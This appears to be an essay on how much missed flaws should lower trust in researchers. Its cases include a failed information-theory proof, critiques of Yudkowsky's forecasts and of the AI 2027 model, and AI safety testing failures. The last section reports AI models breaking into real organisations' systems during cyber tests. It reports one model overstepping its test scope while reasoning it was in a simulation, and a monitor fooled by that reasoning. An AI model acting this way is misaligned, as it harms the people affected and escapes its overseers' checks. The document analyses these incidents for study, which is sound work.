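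A made-up example with two alarms disproves the theorem. Both alarms ring with a small probability c, only the second rings with the same probability, and otherwise neither rings. Let Λ record whether the first alarm rings. Anyone who knows whether the first alarm rang learns nothing more about Λ from the second. But if the second alarm rings, which happens with probability 2c, someone who hears only that alarm must treat both values of Λ as equally likely, and knowing whether the first rang would remove that uncertainty. The error is therefore 2c × ln 2, so ε is about 1.39c.

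Now draw Λ′ from the second alarm alone, which means flipping a coin whenever it rings. Sometimes Λ′ will record a ring although the first alarm was silent. Someone who knows only that the first alarm was silent would give this a probability of about c/2, but hearing the second alarm raises it to a half. KL divergence penalises such a jump heavily, and the new error comes to about c × (½ ln(1/c) + 0.15). That is 5.1 times ε if c is one in a million, 10.1 times ε if it is one in a trillion, and 75 times ε if it is 10⁻⁹⁰. No fixed multiple of ε can cover every case. By contrast, twice the squared Hellinger distance stays at about 1.6 times ε however small c gets. (The theorem assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, but giving the missing ones a small enough probability barely changes these figures.)

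### Who missed what

The harder the wrong step was to notice, the less it should count against Wentworth and Lorell. Harwood and Gillen (2026) write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through the proof for about 20 hours before finding the flaw. By Gillen's account, they had checked it carefully and felt confident of every step. A numerical counterexample with an error more than ten times the original led them to the flaw. If two people can study a proof that closely and still believe it, missing the flaw is weak evidence that Wentworth and Lorell were careless.

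Wentworth and Lorell had considered whether the substitution is valid. A passage in their post argues that a small KL divergence forces √P and √Q close together. That is true, but the approximation needs their ratio to be close to 1, and two very small numbers can be close together while one is a million times the other. Wentworth had told Gillen in August that they already had the Hellinger argument when he thought of the scaling trick, so it was "just a matter of connecting the pieces". The failure of OCB2, the encryption scheme, also came from two arguments that didn't fit together.

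The dismissed counterexamples are harder to excuse. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell disclosed that their own search had found similar violations, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and that they had attributed them to numerical error. Gillen at first thought the same about his, and spent a full day looking for the bug in his code before he began to doubt the theorem.

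Rounding error was a natural explanation. In the alarm example, the error passes 9ε only when c falls below about one in 50 billion. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so calculations that subtract numbers this small from 1 lose much of their accuracy. Gillen and Harwood did get occasional rounding errors. They switched to SymPy, a program that can calculate to any chosen precision, and later found that it too sometimes dropped digits without warning.

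Suppose a researcher is 95% sure of a proof, and her search program reports false violations in 30% of cases when a theorem is true. After a reported violation, the chance that the theorem is false is still only 15%. Numerical error is the most likely explanation, but 15% is too high a risk to leave unchecked when months of work will depend on the answer. Rerunning one suspicious case at higher precision also takes much less time than writing a proof. Because Gillen made the same mistake for a day, it seems fair to treat the dismissal as an ordinary miss, which should lower trust in Wentworth and Lorell somewhat. The wrong step is closer to a flaw that is hard to spot, so missing it should barely lower trust.

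Gillen had earlier missed the flaw himself. Soon after the post appeared, he commented that the scaling step felt "like magic" and made him suspicious, but that everything else made sense to him. The algebra of the scaling step is correct, and the invalid step was in the part he accepted. Still, his suspicion was close to the problem, because scaling produces the cases where the substitution fails. He also said he would spend more time on it, and he did.

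Catching a hard flaw is much stronger evidence about a reviewer than missing one, so Gillen's record on this proof should raise trust in his reviewing despite the miss. The increase should be smaller than for an unaided catch, because he found the flaw on a second attempt, with a partner and a counterexample. We know about his miss only because he wrote down what he thought after his first reading. Harwood has no miss on record, and neither do the readers who silently accepted the proof.

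### How Wentworth and Lorell responded

After Gillen's report, Wentworth and Lorell began posting updates, and at first they questioned his diagnosis. Gillen and Harwood had pointed to the third-order term, the largest part of the KL divergence that the substitution leaves out. Wentworth and Lorell noted that this term also shrinks to zero. It does in the worked example, where it is about 0.033z, but everything else in the calculation shrinks at the same rate, so the omitted term stays at about a sixth of the 0.2z that the substitution keeps.

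Wentworth and Lorell had accepted the problem by their next update. Lorell then helped Gillen and Harwood strengthen the counterexamples until they showed that the error had no upper limit, so weakening the theorem with a larger constant could not save it. Unlike Linus Pauling, who accused his critics of fraud, Wentworth and Lorell responded as careful researchers do after missing a flaw, by thanking their critics and publishing the embarrassing detail about their own search.

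They may even have overreacted. They wrote that they were more than 80% sure they were facing "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". The resampling method did fail for KL divergence, but most of what they had built or hoped to build with it turned out to be sound or recoverable. The forecast is too vague to score exactly, and being wrong once at 80% confidence would not show poor calibration.

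They also started testing new ideas harder. One conjecture was about forcing a distribution to satisfy one condition and then another. Lorell soon disproved its most general form numerically. After some work with a language model, they proved the version they needed for the two redundancy conditions, in which the KL divergence from the original distribution to the doubly altered one is at most the sum of the two separate errors. This holds in the alarm example, where the combined error is about 1.2c and the sum is 1.39c. KL divergence averages over the original distribution, in which Λ never records a ring when the first alarm is silent, so the outcome that breaks the failed theorem has no weight.

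### What fell and what stood

The theorem's failure mainly affected *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which Wentworth and Lorell had posted a day after the theorem. Its proof relied on resampling to satisfy one condition exactly while keeping the errors in the other two small, and without the theorem that proof no longer held. The counterexamples did not show that its conclusion was false, though. In the alarm example, Λ is already a function of the first alarm, so it counts as a deterministic natural latent with no extra error.

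People had also drawn conclusions about the whole research programme from that post. One commenter, who had worried that the work was making no progress on its core ideas, called the result an existence proof that such progress was possible. Once the proof failed, neither that inference nor the closing of the bounty was justified. Gillen and Harwood had been about to attempt the bounty when the apparent proof appeared, but they studied the proof instead, to understand it and improve its constant.

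The *Natural Latents* paper, dated two weeks after the theorem, still stands with one correction. Wentworth and Lorell had felt free to cover only deterministic latents because they thought they had proved that this lost no generality. The online version now has a note withdrawing that claim. The paper's central theorem does not use resampling. It is that if a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and X₁ and X₂ each nearly determine a latent Λ′, then Λ nearly determines Λ′.

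Another researcher reproved this independently with standard information theory. Write H(A|B) for the uncertainty left about A once B is known, and I(A;B|C) for the information that A and B share once C is known. Then:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The uncertainty on the left splits into a part that X₁ would resolve and a part it would not. The unresolved part is at most H(Λ′|X₁). The resolved part is information that X₁ shares with Λ′. Because X₂ nearly determines Λ′, this part can exceed the information X₁ shares with X₂ by at most H(Λ′|X₂). A reader who can follow these steps doesn't need to consider the researchers' other mistakes.

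Some of the failed proof is also reusable, because only the conversion from squared Hellinger distance back to KL divergence fails. The squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the KL divergence, an inequality Wentworth and Lorell had quoted themselves, so their geometric argument still proves that resampling leaves a squared Hellinger distance of at most 9ε.

Lorell published a repair of this kind on 31 October 2025, about two weeks after learning of the flaw. He measured errors by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. A probability is at most twice its average with another, so extreme ratios can't arise, and the square root of this divergence is a true distance. His proof needs no approximation. If the original latent has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂, resampling from X₁ leaves an error of at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both equal ε, this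 is 9ε, the limit he and Wentworth had originally claimed. The new theorem also covers mediation, but Lorell was unsure whether Jensen–Shannon divergence was the right measure for their theory.

### The conjecture in 2026

Gillen and Harwood spent the following months trying to prove or refute the larger conjecture with KL divergence. On 8 January 2026 they reported that they had done neither but thought the conjecture was true. When X₁ and X₂ each had two possible values, the total error of the best deterministic latent they could find was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. With three values each, the ratios clustered around 1.79. They nearly had a proof for the special case in which both variables are evenly split between two values, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the rest within a year or two.

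Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof written with the help of AI models and checked by Lean, a proof assistant. It shows that for any stochastic latent, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Contributors have since reduced the constant to 96. Another researcher had already written a separate formal statement of the conjecture without AI, and connected Lorell's proof to it, so nobody has to trust Lorell or the models to have proved the right statement. A later result showed that the constant must be at least 1.948, which means Gillen and Harwood's searches had missed the worst cases, much as the search in the original post had.

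The new proof shows that Wentworth and Lorell were right about the conjecture, but their 2025 proof is still invalid and the resampling theorem is still false for KL divergence. A reader might therefore trust their sense of which conjectures are worth pursuing about as much as before, while giving less weight to a long proof of theirs that nobody else has checked. Trust should fall most for arguments that rely on small-error approximations and for numerical support from ordinary computer arithmetic. A high-precision search that found no counterexamples would restore much of that trust.

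The flaw should lower trust much less in the two researchers' views on other subjects, such as which approaches to alignment are promising, because skill at proofs is probably a weak guide to those views. The evidence against either researcher is weaker still because they wrote the post together and did not say which of them wrote the faulty passage or first explained away the violations.

Gillen and Harwood's later work is a useful check on how far to trust people who catch a hard flaw. Harwood had shown that some deterministic latent always has an error no larger than the smallest of three quantities: the information that X and Y share, the uncertainty about X given Y, and the uncertainty about Y given X. He and Gillen hoped to finish the proof by showing that a stochastic latent's error could never be much smaller than that minimum. A commenter on their January post refuted the idea in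 a few lines. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits form a natural latent with no error, yet each of the three quantities equals k bits. Gillen and Harwood had thought about this approach for months without noticing such a case, and they thanked the commenter for pointing it out.

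## Disputes over the records of well-known alignment researchers

Many people have to decide how seriously to take a famous researcher who warns that AI will kill everyone, far more than will ever check a proof about natural latents. Some of them can't judge the arguments, so they look at the researcher's record.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

By 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who put the risk this century at a few per cent, thought that many people, especially newcomers, believed this more out of respect for Yudkowsky than because of his arguments. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel used Yudkowsky's past forecasts to urge caution about deferring to him.

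Two of the six examples are predictions that clearly failed. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010 and would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The other examples are harder to score. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team with little computing power writing a program that could improve itself and soon transform the world. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite their large gaps, and had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about consistent choice to predict how advanced AI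 will behave. Finally, Garfinkel said that Yudkowsky had never publicly acknowledged this mixed record.

Garfinkel concluded only that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than to those of other smart people who have thought about the subject for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he thought AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

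That advice would still leave Yudkowsky with a lot of influence. Suppose nine researchers who have studied the risk put it at 5%, and a tenth puts it at 99%. The plain average is 14%, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the one pessimist. Counting the pessimist twice raises the average to 22%.

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is unusually relevant to his current one. Both predict that an emerging technology will soon kill everyone, so a miss on the first should count fairly heavily against the second, although more than 20 years separate them. Nobody would have survived to score the extinction part as correct, but people could have seen the technology arrive, and it didn't. The two clear misses also share a cause. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a large part of why Yudkowsky's institute set out to build AI quickly, so together the misses count for somewhat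 less than two independent errors.

### How Garfinkel chose the examples

The way Garfinkel chose his examples is a bigger problem for his argument. He called them "cherry-picked" himself and said that a full review of Yudkowsky's record would surely look better, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. He also didn't assess anyone else in the same way, though he mentioned that Hanson, in the same debate, had praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

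After a long online discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen his examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He came away thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and his examples were the guiding beliefs that came to mind. He then realised that he couldn't defend calling them the main ones, so he labelled them cherry-picked.

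This makes the examples somewhat more informative than their label suggests. But Garfinkel chose them from memory after forming his impression, and he thought there was a good chance that more reflection would have added favourable ones. A fair test would list the central forecasts from each stage before scoring any of them, and do the same for several of Yudkowsky's contemporaries.

Garfinkel said that in a second version he would either defend the claim about deference properly or drop it, because he had done little to weigh Yudkowsky's bad forecasts against his long study of the subject. He said he might also remove the example about coherence arguments, since commenters had shown him a more charitable reading. He still believed the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. New posts and comments still linked to the original in December 2025 and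 January 2026, and his second thoughts are worth reading alongside it.

### Original ideas and reliable probabilities

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought that Garfinkel's conclusion was plainly false. He thought most other researchers were safe from a similar post only because they had never made any big claims. For anyone who breaks new ground, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Scoring people by their visible misses also rewards those who say little or repeat what others think. Effective altruists, the community most of this audience belonged to, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this much stronger evidence than Yudkowsky's misses.

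Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker's probability estimates do not necessarily deserve extra weight. For example, the first person to take the COVID lab-leak theory seriously may not be the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some are early only because they were confident before the evidence justified it.

Ngo thought the distinction mattered less in practice, because for most decisions noticing the right considerations is more important than having exact probabilities. He would correct Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence and then give them substantial weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a research programme and everyone else is 10% sure. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight gives an estimate of about 20%, compared with 10% if his view gets no special weight.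 Ngo argued that a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision in such an uncertain field.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, answered that the difference can be far larger. Preventing extinction by a pandemic does much less good if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. The work matters in one case out of 10,000 if the chance of that is 99.99%, but in more than half of cases if the chance is below 50%. Even Ngo's modest correction greatly affects a decision like this, because halving a 90% estimate raises the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 55%. Ngo objected that funders would also have to consider how much good money spent on AI could do if Yudkowsky were right.

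Garfinkel's examples give readers some reason to lower Yudkowsky's most confident estimates. They do not show that he deserves no more weight than other experts, because that would require comparing his record with theirs.

### Philosophy as a test of judgment

The blogger omnizoid went much further in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023). A former admirer, omnizoid found Yudkowsky persuasive on quantum physics, a subject the blogger knew nothing about, but wrong on almost every subject the blogger did know. Crichton made the same argument about newspapers. omnizoid concluded that when Yudkowsky disagrees with the experts, his opinion is "virtually no evidence" about who is right.

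The first test is about the zombie argument, that if beings physically identical to people could lack consciousness, then consciousness must be more than physical. Yudkowsky wrote that the standard name for this position was epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects on the physical world, and then argued against that view.

David Chalmers, a leading defender of the zombie argument, replied that he thinks zombies are possible but doesn't endorse epiphenomenalism. He argued that even if consciousness moves certain atoms in our world, we can imagine a world where something else moves the same atoms in the same way and nobody is conscious. Yudkowsky answered that neither view can be true without the other, because a description that leaves out some of the causes of people's behaviour is incomplete. In 2023 he added that he had meant philosophers are confused about what the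 thought experiment shows, not that they openly equate the two views.

Yudkowsky was wrong about the standard name, and he misstated what his opponents think. The encyclopedia entry he cited to show that he was being fair says that people who believe zombies are possible don't have to be epiphenomenalists. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether the first view leads to the second, and many accept that it does if every physical event has a physical cause. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky had made an error but called it quite subtle, and omnizoid admitted to having exaggerated how basic it was.

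The second test is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if deciding what its whole decision procedure outputs, including in any accurate prediction of the agent. The philosopher William MacAskill objected with a case in which someone must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that she put the bomb in the left box because she expected the person to choose the right one. Under functional decision theory, the person should still take the left box, even though they will burn to death.

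There is a serious argument for this, absurd as it sounds. People who would choose the left box almost never find a bomb there and so keep their $100, while people who would choose the right box almost always pay. Before the prediction, it is therefore better to be the first kind of person unless burning to death is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill answers that someone who can see the bomb should decide on that basis. The disagreement is about whether to judge a choice before or after the agent learns the facts, and no proof or experiment has settled it. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein have defended the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals. omnizoid admitted to knowing much less about decision theory than about zombies, and relied mostly on quotations from the theory's critics.

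The third test is animal consciousness. Yudkowsky was almost certain that pigs are not conscious, because he thinks consciousness requires a mind that can reflect on itself. omnizoid pointed out that other mammals have the brain structures associated with feelings in humans, react to injury much as people do, and become addicted to the same drugs. Most scientists who express a view think that all mammals are conscious. Very few people share Yudkowsky's position, though the philosopher Peter Carruthers defended a similar one for years before changing his mind. Nobody can yet prove Yudkowsky wrong, but the same lack of proof makes his near certainty hard to justify.

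The three tests turned up one definite error, one open dispute and one unpopular view that Yudkowsky held much too confidently. A reader who counts all three as errors is mostly measuring how far Yudkowsky agrees with omnizoid. Yudkowsky had once proposed using the rejection of zombies to identify people with good judgment, and omnizoid used the same test but counted the opposite answer as correct.

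The subjects are also only loosely related to AI risk. Decision theory is the closest, since it is about how an ideal agent would choose, but even a complete theory wouldn't show when dangerous AI will arrive or whether people can control it. On AI itself, omnizoid quoted Jacob Cannell's accusation that Yudkowsky misunderstood the physical limits on computing in the brain, but admitted to not knowing what the limit in question was. Yudkowsky defended his claim in reply. The exchange gives readers who can't follow it no reason to trust either of them less.

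Overconfidence is the part of an error most likely to carry over to other subjects, because confidence is partly a general trait. Yudkowsky treated even doubt about physicalism, the view that everything is physical, as a sign of poor reasoning. omnizoid also quotes two of his admirers, Brian Tomasik and Scott Alexander, who find him overconfident. But the amount of overconfidence varies with the subject, so no one can work out from an essay on zombies whether to lower a 99% estimate of doom to 90% or to 30%. Even if only 30% of what Yudkowsky calls nearly certain turned out to be true, his opinion would still give someone who had started at 5% a reason to raise their estimate.

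### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. With it they released a model to forecast when an AI could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), published that June by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines the model's code and the accompanying explanation.

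The model used METR's measurements of AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. At an 80% success rate, the best AI's horizon was about 15 minutes. One version of the forecast assumed that it would take 4.5 months to double and that each later doubling would take 10% less time. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take:

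4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months whether its starting horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond. titotal thought this was a strange property for a curve that the forecasters had given about 40% probability, and found their reasons for choosing it weak. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fitted past data, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years, or never.

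The team answered at length that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They argued that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling time, since the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. They admitted spending little time choosing the curve, but now thought this general kind of growth deserved more weight than they had given it. An AI that outperformed humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. So this part of the critique is still in dispute.

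titotal ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The team traced the discrepancy to a bug. The code assumed that AI tools currently multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 and would eventually multiply it by 8.5. For the halfway point, it used the geometric mean of these two numbers, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. The code therefore made research speed up far too early.

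Fixing the bug moved the forecast nine months later. After the team also fixed problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out and made a few small improvements, the median date for superhuman coders from the simpler of the model's two methods had moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The expected wait from publication nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55. The probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which is still high enough to matter for career planning.

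### What the bug says about the forecasters

*The Practical Value of Flawed Models* was written by someone who had also looked through the code and distrusted the steep curve enough to set its probability close to zero, but who missed most of the problems that titotal found. So the flaws were not obvious to everyone who read the code. But the team says it published the model without testing how well it reproduced the past. Comparing a model's output with known data is routine and would have exposed the bug, so the skipped check is better evidence about the team's judgment than the mistake in the formula.

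A graph that the team used to publicise the forecast is more troubling. Kokotajlo and Alexander, who helped write the scenario, had compared the results of new AI models with its curve and presented them as weak evidence for the forecast. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve had not come from the model, and later agreed that it did not represent the model well. He and Kokotajlo apologised and attributed their communication errors to a lack of polish. Nothing suggests that they meant to deceive anyone, but readers who can't inspect code depend on the people who describe it, so an error like this should make them more careful with the team's charts. titotal also made a mistake, calling part of the explanation a falsehood because it left out a parameter, and apologised after finding the parameter in a table.

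The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and reported how much the fixes together had changed the forecast. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. He also objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title.

A bug in the timeline model removes little of the scenario's original support, because the forecast didn't depend much on the model. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained that the year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing, and that the model mainly explained their reasoning. But if the model mostly expressed what the team already believed, it was never much independent evidence for 2027, and readers who were impressed by the simulations had given them too much credit. One commenter on titotal's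 critique made this point, adding that the intuitions of people with good records still deserved some weight.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's own median for superhuman coders was 2030 when the model gave December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. This is good evidence about his calibration and counts against treating the bug as a sign of general overconfidence.

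The scenario has done better than the code. The team estimated in August 2026 that AI progress was going about 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 had described. They also listed failures, including a prediction that China would have consolidated its AI projects by then, and their biggest error, which was about how much the public would care about AI. People grading their own forecasts have a reason to be generous, so an outside grader would be more convincing. *Introducing AI 2027* praises an essay in which Kokotajlo had tried, years earlier, to describe AI progress up to 2026, but that praise isn't independent either, because it appeared on the blog of his co-author Alexander.

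Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These medians are for a similar milestone, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The changes make it hard to argue that correcting the 2025 model's errors had made an early date implausible, though they do not repair the model itself.

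The flaws should lower trust most in dates that come from complicated simulations with many guessed parameters. They give much less reason to doubt the scenario's forecasts of computing power, which a different contributor, Romeo Dean, produced. They are also weak evidence about the authors' views on what goals an AI would develop, because those views don't depend on the timeline code and require a different kind of judgment.

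The team's newer method should be checked separately. It estimates how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolates the gain above 1, which the old code had handled wrongly. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo assumes that AI now doubles programmers' speed, the gain doubles every five months, and the milestone arrives when AI multiplies speed by 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. With the doubling time of about 3.5 months that Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it would take 15 months. The arithmetic is easy to verify, but the inputs are still partly guesses. The team also disclosed that its larger model had until recently left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms.

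## What safety teams' own missed flaws say about their other findings

Teams do most safety testing using shared procedures, such as a standard test setup or a program that scans the results for problems. When a shared procedure has a flaw, everyone who relies on it can make the same mistake, however careful they are. A missed flaw may then be stronger evidence about the procedure than about the person who used it, and it can undermine the findings of colleagues who made no error of their own.

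### An open connection

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can carry out cyberattacks on fictional companies inside a closed network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

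The missed flaw is the open connection. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several AI developers, built all the tests involved. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the flaw until late July.

The internet connection was hard to find by reading transcripts. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Trying to open an outside web page from an affected test machine would have revealed the connection immediately.

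Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner. A month later, the company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The missed flaw is therefore strong evidence that the procedure lacked an easy and important check, but weak evidence about the people who read transcripts.

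### Which other tests had the same problem

Anyone who relies on Irregular's other tests needs to know how far the fault extended. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different one. The accounts may partly describe different things, since Irregular wrote mainly about a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain. A fault in one scenario would leave the others unaffected, but if the fault lay in how the test machines connected to the network, every scenario that ran on them is suspect. That includes the scores, because a model with internet access may have found outside help or wasted time on the wrong target. Until someone reconciles the two accounts, it makes sense to check all the scenarios that ran on those machines.

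Anthropic also checked its own tests for similar faults. It found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Earlier in the year, it had discovered that other misconfigurations had exposed some models' private reasoning to the training process, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another flaw the company had missed, an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier.

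In each case, people believed a safeguard was working when it wasn't. One such miss would be weak evidence about other teams at the company. When an assurance depends on a setting, several such misses are a good reason to ask whether anyone has tested that setting. They are a much weaker reason to doubt findings that don't depend on a setting.

The search for incidents also had a flaw that Anthropic missed. Its July review covered 141,006 test runs but left out a set of transcripts, including the fourth incident, from runs that also turned out to have internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

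The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Its designers also knew what those four looked like. Incidents that every search is bad at finding would not be among the known ones, which is also a problem for capture-recapture estimates.

### Four companies and one evaluator

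Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. Fortune (2026) reported that Irregular had accidentally given Meta's model access to the internet. OpenAI also disclosed that a misconfigured outside test had let its models reach the public internet. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

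One error by a shared evaluator is enough to cause the same problem at four companies, though it may look like four separate failures. If each company independently had a 10% chance of making such an error, all four would make it only one time in 10,000. Irregular said in August that all the disclosures up to then came from the same underlying issue.

Each company still had a chance to catch the problem, and none did. But this is weak evidence about which of them is least careful, because a flaw that survives for months in a shared service is usually one that every customer missed. If one customer had noticed the open connection and told Irregular, Irregular could have closed it for everyone. As with the failed hardness hypotheses in computer science, the miss should lower trust in the whole group. It is a reason to doubt that any AI company checks its contractors' test environments unless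 it can show that it does.

EDRM (2026), a legal technology organisation, warns against blaming one evaluator, Irregular, for all of that summer's incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Irregular had no part in that test or in a separate incident involving the Kimi model, and closing its open connection would not have prevented either.

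### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely believed them.

Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported an incident from its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so a misconfiguration could not account for what Claude Mythos 5 did. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, and these affected real people and organisations.

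By September Anthropic had changed its mind, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that in July the company had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs.

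This error reveals more about Anthropic's other findings than the open connection does, because safety researchers often use a model's written reasoning as evidence of why it acted. One of Anthropic's monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts afterwards, had the same weakness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers showed it only what had happened, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A finding that a model meant no harm is therefore weaker if it relies mainly on the model's own account.

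### METR's doubts about the catch rate

Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect behaviour this bad. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no solution within its rules and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. An audit that never creates the conditions in which a model misbehaves will almost never catch that behaviour, even if the auditors do everything else well.

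Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed the argument for this rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the report's public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

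METR's judgment is about how often the assessment would catch a severe problem. That judgment would stand even if every statement in Anthropic's report were true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden misalignment. If an assessment would catch such a problem 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch the problem half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if it would catch it a fifth of the time, to about 8%. METR was asking whether the catch rate is high enough for a clean result to lower the chance much, and a single miss could not answer that question.

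A low catch rate can weaken several parts of an argument at once. Anthropic argued that unknown severe misalignment was unlikely, based partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its assessment of the current ones. If similar assessments would have missed problems in the earlier models, Anthropic's good experience with those models is weaker evidence too. The models' limited capabilities are a more independent reason for confidence, but this reason will disappear as the models improve.

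METR had already questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment in its March review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. The same doubt has returned seven months later, so it deserves more weight than a new one. Still, Anthropic's case differs from that of a reviewer who keeps forgetting to recount a survey after a colleague has explained the problem. As Anthropic itself says, nobody yet knows how to build a test that reliably finds a model's worst behaviour.

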